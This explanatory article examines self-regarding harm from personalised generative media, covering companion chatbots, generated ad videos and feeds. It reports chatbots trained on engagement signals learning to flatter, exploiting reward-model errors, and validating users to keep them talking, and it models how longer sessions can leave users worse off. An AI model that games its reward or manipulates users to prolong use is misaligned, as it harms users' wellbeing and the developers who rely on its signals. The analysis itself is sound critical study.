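# Self-regarding harm from private, personalised generative media

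## What is self-regarding harm, and what is new about media made for one person?

Self-regarding harm is harm that falls mainly on the person whose own choices bring it about. Heavy drinking and gambling are the usual examples. Generative AI has added a less familiar candidate, personalised generative media. This is text, images, audio or video that a model produces for a particular user, rather than items a system picks from a shared stock. Examples include a picture somebody requests from an image tool and a reply in a companion app, a product built around a continuing social or romantic relationship with a chatbot. These systems can adapt to one person and show the result to nobody else, so if the result is bad for that person, there may be nobody else able to notice.

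The idea of self-regarding harm comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he distinguished conduct that concerns only the person acting from conduct that affects others, and argued that society may use compulsion only where others are affected. Mill conceded that people who ruin their own health usually harm their families to some extent, but he thought society could step in only if the conduct broke a definite duty to someone else or put them at definite risk. In his view, the state should not punish anyone merely for being drunk, but it may punish a soldier or police officer for being drunk on duty. By the same test, an adult who stays up until three in the morning talking to a chatbot and feels wretched the next day has suffered a self-regarding harm, but if they were supposed to be looking after a small child, they have also broken a duty to someone else.

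The label "self-regarding" is open to dispute when a company designed the product the user chose, tuned it to users' reactions and earned money from its use. A critic can say that the company is then partly responsible for the harm. The definition allows for this, since it specifies only who is harmed.

### Selecting, generating on request, generating unasked

A personalised screen can get its contents in three ways, and they differ in how much of the result exists for one person alone.

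A video feed such as Instagram's Reels selects from clips that other people have uploaded. The system predicts which clips a given user will watch and puts those first, so only the order is personal. Two users may see entirely different sequences, but other people can also find each clip, and the system cannot show what nobody has made. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the company's present supply as two large sets of content, one from friends and accounts the user follows and the other from creators the user does not follow.

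An image tool generates new pictures on request. With Muse Image, which Meta announced in July 2026, the user describes a picture, the model generates it, and the user keeps it or rewords the description and tries again. Nobody else has to see the result. The user is limited by what they think to ask for and bother to type, rather than by what other people have already uploaded. The user's words may not be the only input, though. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, the image model also "draws on Instagram for social context".

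A system can generate media without a prompt by inferring from a person's past behaviour what they would like, then making it and showing it to them. In January 2026, Zuckerberg said that people opening Meta's apps would soon find an AI that understands them and can show them great content "or even generate great personalized content for you" (Fortune, 2026). He also promised that feeds would help people improve their lives in the ways they themselves want, so the stated purpose goes beyond holding attention. In July he told investors on the Meta call that Meta would add a third set of content to the two existing ones, a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". Both statements are about plans. The July one is also ambiguous, because the third set could include clips that users make with Meta's new models and post for everyone, and those would still be shared content.

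Companion chat falls between generating on request and generating unasked. The user normally writes first, but a message like "I had an awful day" specifies almost nothing about the reply. The model determines the tone, the length, the degree of affection and the closing question that invites another message. If the product has a memory, these depend partly on what the user has said before. The reply may also include relationship-seeking behaviour, which few users explicitly request. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for warmth, simulated emotion and self-disclosure aimed at building a bond with the user.

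Most studies of people concern either companion chat or recommended video. Companion chat is closer to media generated without a request, because the model writes each reply for one reader, but a conversation requires the user to take part, while a stream of videos does not. Studies of recommended video show what happens when a system becomes very good at choosing from a stock of videos shared by all users. They don't show whether the same effects would appear, or grow, if a generator replaced that stock.

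### What became of Vibes and Sora

Two products from the autumn of 2025 resemble private video made for one person. In late September, Meta added Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated clips, to its Meta AI app. OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September, at first only for iPhones in the United States and Canada. *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025) reported at the time that both products recommended new videos based on what a person had already engaged with. OpenAI had raised the worries quoted in that headline in its launch announcement.

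A model generated every clip in the Vibes and Sora feeds, mostly at the request of other users. Meta tells people who post to Vibes that their clips are public and visible to everyone on its Meta AI and Vibes apps and websites. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a ranking system that chose among users' posts. Both apps therefore let users generate clips on request, but viewers mainly saw a selection of clips that others had posted, rather than new video generated for them alone.

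Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, a commentary from the weeks after the launches, associated Vibes with the large majority of users who only watch and Sora with the smaller group who edit and share. The commentator preferred Vibes and found it calming, but acknowledged that Sora was far ahead in the App Store charts. According to the commentary, Sora's fans scrolled the feed but mainly enjoyed making clips, often featuring themselves or their friends, and spent surprising amounts of time doing so. This is one commentator's impression, supported by a week of download rankings. If it is right, Sora owed its early success to its least private feature.

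Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the product. Axios gave commercial reasons: Sora was using a great deal of scarce computing power, and OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. A licensing deal with Disney that would have brought a $1 billion investment fell through at the same time. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. This history does not show whether people want video made for them alone, or whether it would be good for them.

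Meta brought Vibes to Europe, where, as The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes" in Europe* noted, the feed also adjusts its suggestions to each user's tastes. By early February 2026 the company was testing a separate Vibes app, which eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) described as TikTok with every clip made by AI. Social Media Today reported that the first version was in Brazil and Mexico. An undated Meta help page explains how to remove clips from the Vibes app and feed, and says the apps are not yet available everywhere. This suggests that Vibes is still running, but it is not evidence of how many people watch it. The page also says that a user who removes a clip from the public feed can still see it in a personal media section and post it again later, which shows how closely public and private use are linked within one product.

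### Private feedback and third-party oversight

Private feedback consists of the signals a user gives a system that only the user and the company can see: ratings, replies, watch time and return visits. Some of it is deliberate, like the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that Meta invites from people who have just remixed a clip. Much of it is a by-product of use. Sora's feed could take account of views, likes and remixes, and OpenAI said it might also consider a person's ChatGPT history unless they switched that off. A comment under a public video is also feedback, but it isn't private because other viewers can read it.

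Third-party oversight is scrutiny of what a user is shown by someone who is neither the user nor the provider. A private system has no such oversight, though the provider may hold complete logs and may search them for trouble. The provider is the only party able to do this, and it has an interest in the use continuing. On the Meta call, chief financial officer Susan Li said that the company's revenue is driven by its ability to deliver engaging experiences and by how well it makes money from that engagement. Advertising on its apps brought in $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion. Meta also tells users that it draws on their chats with its assistant to improve its AI and, in some regions, to personalise content and ads. These interests do not mean that Meta would ignore signs of harm in its logs.

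Media made for one person has no wider audience to notice when something is wrong. A friend who has seen the same programme as you can say that it is making you miserable. A critic can review it, a journalist can write about it, and a researcher can collect a thousand examples and count what is in them. All of this requires that more than one person receives the same material, or at least that other people can look at it. Sora's safeguards relied partly on other people seeing the material. Besides automated scanning and staff checks, OpenAI asked viewers to report posts that seemed to break its rules, which works because a post has many viewers. Only the user sees a reply in a companion chat, and they may not report it because they are enjoying it.

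Shared feeds are only partly open to outsiders. An outsider can watch any public clip on Vibes but cannot see the sequence of two hundred clips that one person watched on a given night, and the harm may come from the sequence. Companies can also delete the records. OpenAI says it will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora after any final period for users to export it. Unless someone outside the company obtained a copy, the evidence of what the feed showed to whom will be lost.

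Some privacy features also shut out the provider. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta introduced an incognito mode for its assistant, for conversations that, Zuckerberg said on the Meta call, "even Meta can't see". If so, the company presumably cannot use those conversations to make the assistant more appealing to the people having them, and it cannot notice if one of them is being harmed. Users can still show a friend the screen, but they have to decide for themselves that something needs showing. People do have good reasons to want such a mode. Kirk and colleagues cite accounts of AI companions giving advice without judgement and relieving loneliness, and a person might never ask for that kind of help with somebody else watching.

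### How many people use these systems

The best figures on the use of AI for companionship come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave to 2,026 adults, representative of the UK census, before a trial of relationship-seeking AI. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the 33% were therefore occasional users, and the question was broad enough to include someone who had once asked a chatbot how to get over a quarrel.

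Companion apps account for a small part of this. Only 5% had used AI designed for companionship and relationships, while 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for these conversations. The 68% must be a share of the people who use AI this way, since only 33% had done so at all. A count of companion-app subscribers would therefore miss most of the activity. General assistants have also become more companionable. Kirk and colleagues had a model grade the replies of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

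Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of teenagers in the United States use AI for companionship. That figure and the British 33% come from different countries and surveys, so the gap between them can't be attributed to age alone. Within the UK sample, the odds of having used AI for companionship fell by about 2% with each additional year of age, so a 60-year-old had roughly half the odds of a 20-year-old. Mill meant his principle of non-interference to apply only to adults.

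Recommended video has a much larger audience. Instagram alone has 2 billion daily users, according to Zuckerberg on the Meta call, and the time they spend on it grew by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations. Companion services are smaller but still large. Kirk and colleagues write that services including Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have together gathered hundreds of millions of users, though that total may include people who tried one once and left.

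Use of AI for companionship is also uneven. In the UK sample, heavy AI users were 15.5 times as likely as people who had rarely or never used AI to have turned to it for companionship in the past year, and moderate users were 4.7 times as likely. Part of the difference is opportunity, since people who rarely use chatbots have few chances to confide in one.

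## How does a system learn to make media for one person?

Private feedback shapes what a person sees next through a five-step loop. The system records a signal, such as how long the person watched a clip. It combines this with earlier signals to estimate their taste, then produces an output to match. The person reacts, and the system uses the reaction to update the estimate, the underlying model, or both. Updating the model changes what every user gets, rather than just that person.

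*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary feed usually chooses among existing items. A model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, scores how well the two lists match, and ranks the items by score. It learns those numbers mainly from clicks, purchases and ratings. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as a search over every video that a model could make, rather than over a finite pool. The user's feedback can then change the content of the next clip, as well as the order of existing ones.

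### Kuaishou's generated advertisements

*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system makes advertisements for a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

The system first needs a compact way to describe videos. One model converts each existing video into eight codes, each with 8,192 possible values. Four codes represent the content, such as the topic and the objects on screen, and four represent the style, rhythm and atmosphere.

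1. **Signal.** The platform logs which ads a person sees, how long they watch, what they click and what they buy.
2. **Estimate.** A second model takes this history, along with the person's age, gender, region and type of device, and predicts the codes of a video that the person will want. This takes about a tenth of a second.
3. **Output.** A language model turns the codes and the product details into a shot-by-shot script, which specifies the scenes, camera movement and pacing. Three agents then produce the video. All three use the same language model with different prompts: one plans the pictures and calls video-generation tools, one adds speech and music, and one adds subtitles, effects and a prompt to buy. This takes about three minutes.
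4. **Reaction.** The viewer clicks, likes, saves, buys or moves on.
5. **Update.** The model that predicts codes trains continuously on the incoming logs. Engineers update the script model and the agents periodically.

User feedback is the main reward in training. Real clicks and purchases are sparse and often arrive late, so Cheng and colleagues add estimates of engagement from the platform's existing ranking models. Part of the reward is therefore a prediction of what users would do. Two further scores, for video quality and for fit with the predicted interests, act as minimum standards. For the agents that make the videos, the reward is:

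reward = feedback − λ₁ × (shortfall in fit) − λ₂ × (shortfall in quality)

Each shortfall is zero once a video reaches the threshold, and training adjusts the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ according to how far the videos fall short. More clicks or purchases always raise the reward, but above the thresholds, better quality raises it only if it also brings more feedback.

In live tests, the full system raised ad revenue by up to 1.87% over Kuaishou's existing generative recommender, which predicts codes but uses them to pick from finished videos. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to personalised video generation, but using the new codes just to select existing ads had already raised revenue by 0.9%. This suggests that generation, including the scripts, agents and reward training, accounts for only about half of the gain. Even a small percentage can be worth a lot to a large advertising business,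 but revenue is a poor measure of whether viewers were better off.

The ads are also less individual than the method might suggest, because people with similar predicted tastes may see the same video. Three minutes is too long to keep a viewer waiting, so the system stores finished videos under their codes. If a user's predicted codes match a stored video, the system shows it immediately. If only the content codes match, it shows a video on the same subject in a different style and queues the missing version. If nothing matches, it shows the video with the nearest codes. The paper's example user is a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care, household essentials and good value, a description that fits many people.

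The reported test covers only advertisements. A purchase is a fairly clear sign of success for an advertiser, but an entertainment feed has no equivalent, so it would have to rely more on signals such as watch time and likes.

Xu and colleagues propose a more personal version that would store a profile of each user's interests, preferred style, "implicit needs" and buying habits, such as price sensitivity. It would use viewing time and purchases to revise the next ad for that person, and could plan a series in which early ads establish a need and later ones press for a sale. They have made demonstrations, mainly with GPT-4o and Sora 2, but have not deployed the system.

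### Conversation and memory in companion chat

A companion chatbot repeats the loop much faster than a video feed, since every reply is an output and every message from the user is a reaction. It can adapt within a conversation without further training, because the model receives the earlier messages as input and tends to continue in the same style.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe training the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not favour replies containing them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the chat model was copying the style of earlier turns and amplifying it.

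Memory carries this adaptation from one conversation to the next. The product stores facts about the user or passages from old chats, and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have adopted persistent memory, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). A companion app could store the fact that a user dreads Sunday evenings and bring it up the following Sunday.

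Some research systems turn a user's history into an explicit estimate of their taste. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a record of the user's preferences, acts on it, and revises it after feedback, for instance when the user's favourite drink changes. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to summarise each person's past conversations as a short "persona", which might record that the user likes answers with statistics and concrete evidence.

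### Training a chatbot on ratings and continued use

Memory leaves the chatbot's general habits unchanged. To change those, developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an output, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well. Typically, people compare two replies, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

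Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%.

Developers can also train a reward model to predict what users do. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early example from the companion app Chai. Chai's developers trained one small reward model to predict whether the conversation would continue after a reply, and another to predict whether the user would ask for a different reply. The first lengthened conversations far more than the second. The developers also tracked how many users returned over 30 days.

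*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot using heart reactions to messages from Meta's general assistant. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but people who gave more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions of the resulting chatbot on live users. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline. The version with a larger weight received 28% more, which is still only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

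The training changed the chatbot's manner for everyone in the test groups, including people who never tapped a heart. It became more cheerful and began to say goodbye at odd moments, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more heavily trained version, which sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot quicker to end a conversation, whereas Chai's training on continuation made conversations longer, even though both signals seem to measure whether people like the product.

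Meta used feedback more indirectly to train its AI characters. Nie and colleagues aimed to increase engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much each user used them. The main training reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help select replies for training.

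They decided against training the chatbot directly on the predictions because users' reactions were misleading. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups could learn to flatter. People also tended to give a thumbs-up to an answer but not to the useful clarifying question that came before it.

Even a higher score from the main reward model did not guarantee more use. One version of the chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but use per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team took this as a sign that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards aimed for a win rate of around 60%. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains in the week-long tests were 8.8% in how regularly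 people used the chatbot and 19.4% in how much they used it.

One of these versions could add an unrequested picture to a conversation. It raised regularity of use by 2.1% over the previous version, though other improvements contributed. Meta had already generated some unrequested images in private chats before Zuckerberg spoke of doing so in feeds.

MiniMax, which makes the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, gives a similar account in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her*. It trains its role-play model on signals including how long people stay and when they press the button for a new reply. Users press it most at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, which suggests that they are trying to get an important moment right. MiniMax calls session length a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction". It publishes no figures to support this, and some long sessions will come from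 people who meant to stop earlier.

### Reward models for individual users

The reward models at Chai, Meta and MiniMax pool the reactions of many people, so they can miss minority tastes. Jin and colleagues examined 5,000 users in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and found that 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies, while 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. A chatbot trained to please the average user in that group would serve the 4.9% poorly. Users of companion chatbots may well have a different mix of tastes.

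One solution is to share most of the reward model and fit a small part of it to each user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a simple form of this. The model learns a set of features from many people's choices, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward for user u = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The system uses the same features for everyone but gives each user their own weights. If one feature happened to track warmth and another brevity, a person who liked short, affectionate replies would have high weights on both. The system can estimate a new user's weights from a few dozen pairs of replies that the user has ranked.

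Jin and colleagues instead give the reward model the persona as an input. Their chatbot writes 64 possible replies to a message, the reward model scores each one for that persona, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. *P-GenRM* (2026) extends what a personal reward model can score to criteria such as sensitivity, nuance and "philosophical engagement".

This research has had little data on each person. After filtering, one of the datasets in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each. The other has thousands of judgements of Reddit post summaries per person, but from only 40 people. A companion app with a year of somebody's daily conversations would have far richer material, though most of it would be ordinary chat with no explicit ratings.

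### One shared model or one for each user

A system can personalise its output by giving a shared model information about the user as input, or by training part of a model on that user alone. The first method is called conditioning. The information can be stored memories, a persona or, in Kuaishou's case, the user's viewing history. Conditioning leaves the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, the same for everybody.

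Training on one user normally means adding an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies a shared model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) explains how a phone can train an adapter on its owner's history, using each past record as an example. An adapter can draw on the entire history, while conditioning is limited by how much text the model can take in at once. Training on the phone could also keep the data from the provider, with the same trade-off as Meta's incognito mode.

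The main obstacle is cost. As *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a separate full model for every user would quickly exhaust a data centre's memory. Operators can keep one shared model and swap in small adapters, but training an adapter for each person still takes a lot of computing. One such method needs 4.19 million parameters per user, according to *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), which questions how much of a personal adapter is really personal. (LoRA is a common type of adapter.)

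Researchers have found options between the two approaches that need fewer computing resources. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses a second model to generate an adapter from a user's profile, with no training on that user. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers per person and can update them as new feedback arrives without changing the shared model.

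As far as their published accounts show, companies have deployed systems that personalise by conditioning a shared model. Persistent memory in the major assistants works this way, and so does Kuaishou's prediction of codes from a user's history. Meta's and MiniMax's accounts of their chat products describe training models that serve many users. A company could be using private adapters without publishing anything about them.

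A companion that seems to know one person also behaves in ways its shared model learned from many other people's reactions. Deleting the companion's memory would remove what it had stored about the user, but not anything the shared model had already learned from that user's feedback.

### What the signals leave out

The signals in these systems come almost entirely from inside the product, and many arrive within minutes. They leave out much of what would count as harm to the user:

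- **Sleep lost.** A message sent at two in the morning counts as continued conversation, just like one sent at two in the afternoon. The provider can see the time, but usually not when the user has to get up.
- **Plans dropped.** If somebody cancels dinner with a friend to keep chatting, the system records a longer session. A developer who treats session length as satisfaction would count the evening as a success.
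- **Later judgement.** A heart or a purchase records how somebody felt at the time. If they regret it the next morning, the original signal stays the same. They may use the product less, but they might also do that because they are busy or bored.

Chat could capture more of this than a video feed, because people can describe their lives in words. A user might tell a companion that they are exhausted from staying up to talk to it, and the companion might save the remark in its memory. But the reward model would learn nothing from the remark unless the developers had made such remarks count against earlier replies.

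Longer-term signals are also technically difficult to use. Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as future targets, but warn that a reward model has trouble predicting outcomes that are very distant or only weakly connected to any particular reply. Lost sleep presents the same problem because it may follow from two hundred pleasant messages, with no single reply identifiable as the mistake during training.

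## Why can giving people more of what they choose leave them worse off?

MiniMax's claim that session length predicts satisfaction depends on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. On this assumption, someone who keeps watching must prefer it to anything else they could be doing, so a provider that lengthens sessions makes its users happier. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain how this assumption can mislead even a provider that cares only about its users' happiness.

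They compare the provider to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love them and want more, or may hope somebody moves the bowl away. Refilling it is generous but may make things worse. People's choices also differ from their plans in ordinary media use. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, cite a study of the DVD service Quickflix, whose customers put films in a rental queue and then watched them in a different order.

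### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a user who goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to keep going.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- **p** is the probability that an item makes the user continue automatically. The paper calls this "moreishness".
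- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self's interest persists.
- **W** is the value of the outside option, meaning what the user would get from spending that time on something else, such as sleep.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It looks ahead to the whole session, including the part it will not control.

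A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still interested. They see one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item adds v to their welfare and subtracts W.

In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The user sees one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). The reflective self gets nothing from these items, and each still costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

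expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here is the user's net benefit compared with spending the time elsewhere. If utility would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user's interest lasts five items on average. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to stop and nothing else changes.

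| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Session length doubles while the benefit to the user disappears. A provider tracking session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts, and remark that these are often the heaviest users. They also prove that if the provider can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

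### Why session length is ambiguous

Now suppose the provider keeps p at 0 and makes the content more interesting, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions again grow from 5 items to 10, but utility also rises from 5 to 10. The provider would see the same increase in session length as when p rose to 5/6 and the user's utility fell to zero. If it showed the two versions to different groups and compared session lengths, it would rate them equally.

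Longer sessions can be a bad sign even for someone with no impulsive self. If q rises to 0.9 but the value of each item falls to 1.3, the session still lasts 10 items, but utility falls from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over ten messages would have the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

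Making content more moreish can leave people better off, because whatever makes an item hard to leave may also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, with q and W as before. Utility then peaks at 6.5 when p is about 0.55 and sessions last a little over 6 items. If p rises further, sessions keep getting longer, and utility falls to zero by the time they reach 14.5 items. A provider with dull content would therefore be right to make it more gripping, but couldn't tell from session length alone when to stop.

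If sessions grow longer but fewer people open the app, that suggests the content is hard to stop and not very rewarding. Return visits are a weak test of how much people benefit, because those without better alternatives will keep coming back whether they gain a little or a lot. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people whose sessions exceeded 20 minutes typically returned about 2.7 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. That could mean that long sessions satisfy people, or that heavy users both stay longer and return sooner.

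Changes to the design can be more informative. A suggested break makes little difference to somebody who is still interested, but gives somebody continuing on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. Autoplay removes a natural break, so if switching it on increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

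Ratings may also provide information that choices don't. Anwar and colleagues model which items people choose, rather than how long they stay. They give each item an "enrichment" score for its inherent value to the user and a "temptation" score for its immediate appeal. They assume that a person chooses the item with the highest weighted average of the two scores, and that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing it.

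For example, suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a gossip video scores 3 and 7. Someone who gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when choosing will pick the gossip video, by 5.4 to 4.4. If they give it a weight of 0.7 when rating, they will rate the documentary higher, by 6.2 to 4.2. The assumption that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing is plausible for someone rating a film they have finished, but less so for someone tapping a heart in the middle of a chat. Users of Meta's assistant often gave hearts to friendly farewells, which does not suggest careful reflection.

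Recommending only enriching items would not solve the problem either, because people may ignore them. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had fewer alternatives. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the person would do without it. Someone who would otherwise scroll through rubbish may benefit from a good video that is tempting enough to keep them watching, while a student avoiding exam revision may be better off with no recommendation.

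### The content manifold

Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of content a platform can choose from its "content manifold". Each possible feed has its own values of p, q and v, which the platform cannot observe. The platform can only change features it can measure, such as topic, and see how session length changes. Whether longer sessions are good for users depends on which combinations of p, q and v are available.

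The paper compares some ranges of content to salad and others to junk food. If nothing in the range is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, the feed with the longest sessions will be close to the best one for the user. This isn't guaranteed if the range includes very moreish content, or content whose value varies a lot.

A platform can also mix different kinds of content, and p, q and v are then weighted averages of the values for each kind. In the earlier example, mixing equal parts of content with p = 0.8 and content with p = 0 gives an average p of 0.4 and reduces the number of unwanted items from 4 to about 0.7. The number falls by much more than half because every item that is easy to leave gives the reflective self a chance to stop.

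The model doesn't include a generator, so we can only infer what would change if a generator replaced a fixed stock of content. With a fixed stock, the platform can offer only the combinations of p, q and v in existing content. Suppose the most moreish feed it can assemble for a user has p = 0.5. In the worked example, the user then keeps a utility of at least 4, whatever the platform does to lengthen the session. A generator might be able to make content with p = 5/6, and a provider that maximised session length would then leave the user with no utility.

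The same generator might also make more valuable content, such as a clip that answers a user's exact question. Cheng and colleagues present this as the main advantage of Kuaishou's system, since a fixed pool of content serves people badly when their interests fall outside it. Adding new content can raise both the longest possible session and the highest possible utility. Whether the user gets a longer session or more utility depends on what the provider rewards. In an entertainment feed, a reward like Kuaishou's, which treats quality only as a minimum standard, could favour content that is harder to stop watching.

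Personalisation could add to the effect because people differ in what they find hard to stop watching. A generated clip only has to appeal to one person, while an uploaded video usually has to appeal to many. Nobody yet knows whether generators can make videos that are harder to stop watching than the best of the billions that people have uploaded.

The model fits a video feed better than a companion chat, where the user has to write something before the next reply appears. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a menu of videos and assume that having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, although an appealing thumbnail can set it off again. A question at the end of a companion's reply might have the same effect as a thumbnail, but they do not consider conversations.

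### How far ahead users must plan

Users may be able to get better items by refusing tempting ones, so that the system learns to offer something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In this model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The system is designed to maximise engagement and uses each response to update its estimate of what kind of user they are.

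One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps people talking by validating their feelings but may delay real progress. Suppose each conversation in this mode is worth 8 to a particular user, while a more challenging mode would be worth 10 but keep them talking for less time. The system offers the affirming mode by default because enough other users prefer it.

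The user can accept the affirming mode every time, or refuse it once and get the challenging mode from then on. Refusing means getting nothing from the first conversation. If the user values each conversation at γ times the one before it, where γ is less than 1, the two options are worth:

accept = 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)

refuse = 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of conversations ahead that the user takes into account. If r(a) is the value of the tempting option and r(b) the value of the better one, refusing pays only if

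planning horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

In the example, the user must look more than 5 conversations ahead. If the tempting option were worth 9.5, they would have to look 20 ahead. The closer the tempting option is in value to the better one, the further ahead the user must look. The user then loses little each time, but the losses continue for as long as they use the product. Users who don't plan far enough ahead accept the tempting option, and the system has no incentive to change.

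A signal that takes a little effort to send can shorten the horizon. Shirali imagines a button that brings no direct benefit when pressed. Users who are happy with the tempting option have no reason to press it, so pressing it shows that a user wants something else. Users who press it no longer have to refuse the tempting option completely to show this, and can still get some value from it. If pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1 and people engage with the affirming mode for twice as long as with the challenging one, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 conversations to 3.5.

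These numbers are probably optimistic. Shirali assumes that users know how much each option is worth to them and that the system knows every type of user's strategy, which is why one refusal can be enough. In practice, a user might close a chat early because they are dissatisfied or because they have reached their bus stop.

Feeds already have buttons such as "not interested", but people seldom use them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that makes it easier for people to tell YouTube Shorts what they want. It suggests preferences while they watch, asks for quick feedback, and steers the feed by simulating viewing behaviour and adding or removing videos. A comparison group used a version that left them to take the initiative. Over ten days, Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times in the comparison group. Videos they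 wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds, against 20.3% in the comparison group.

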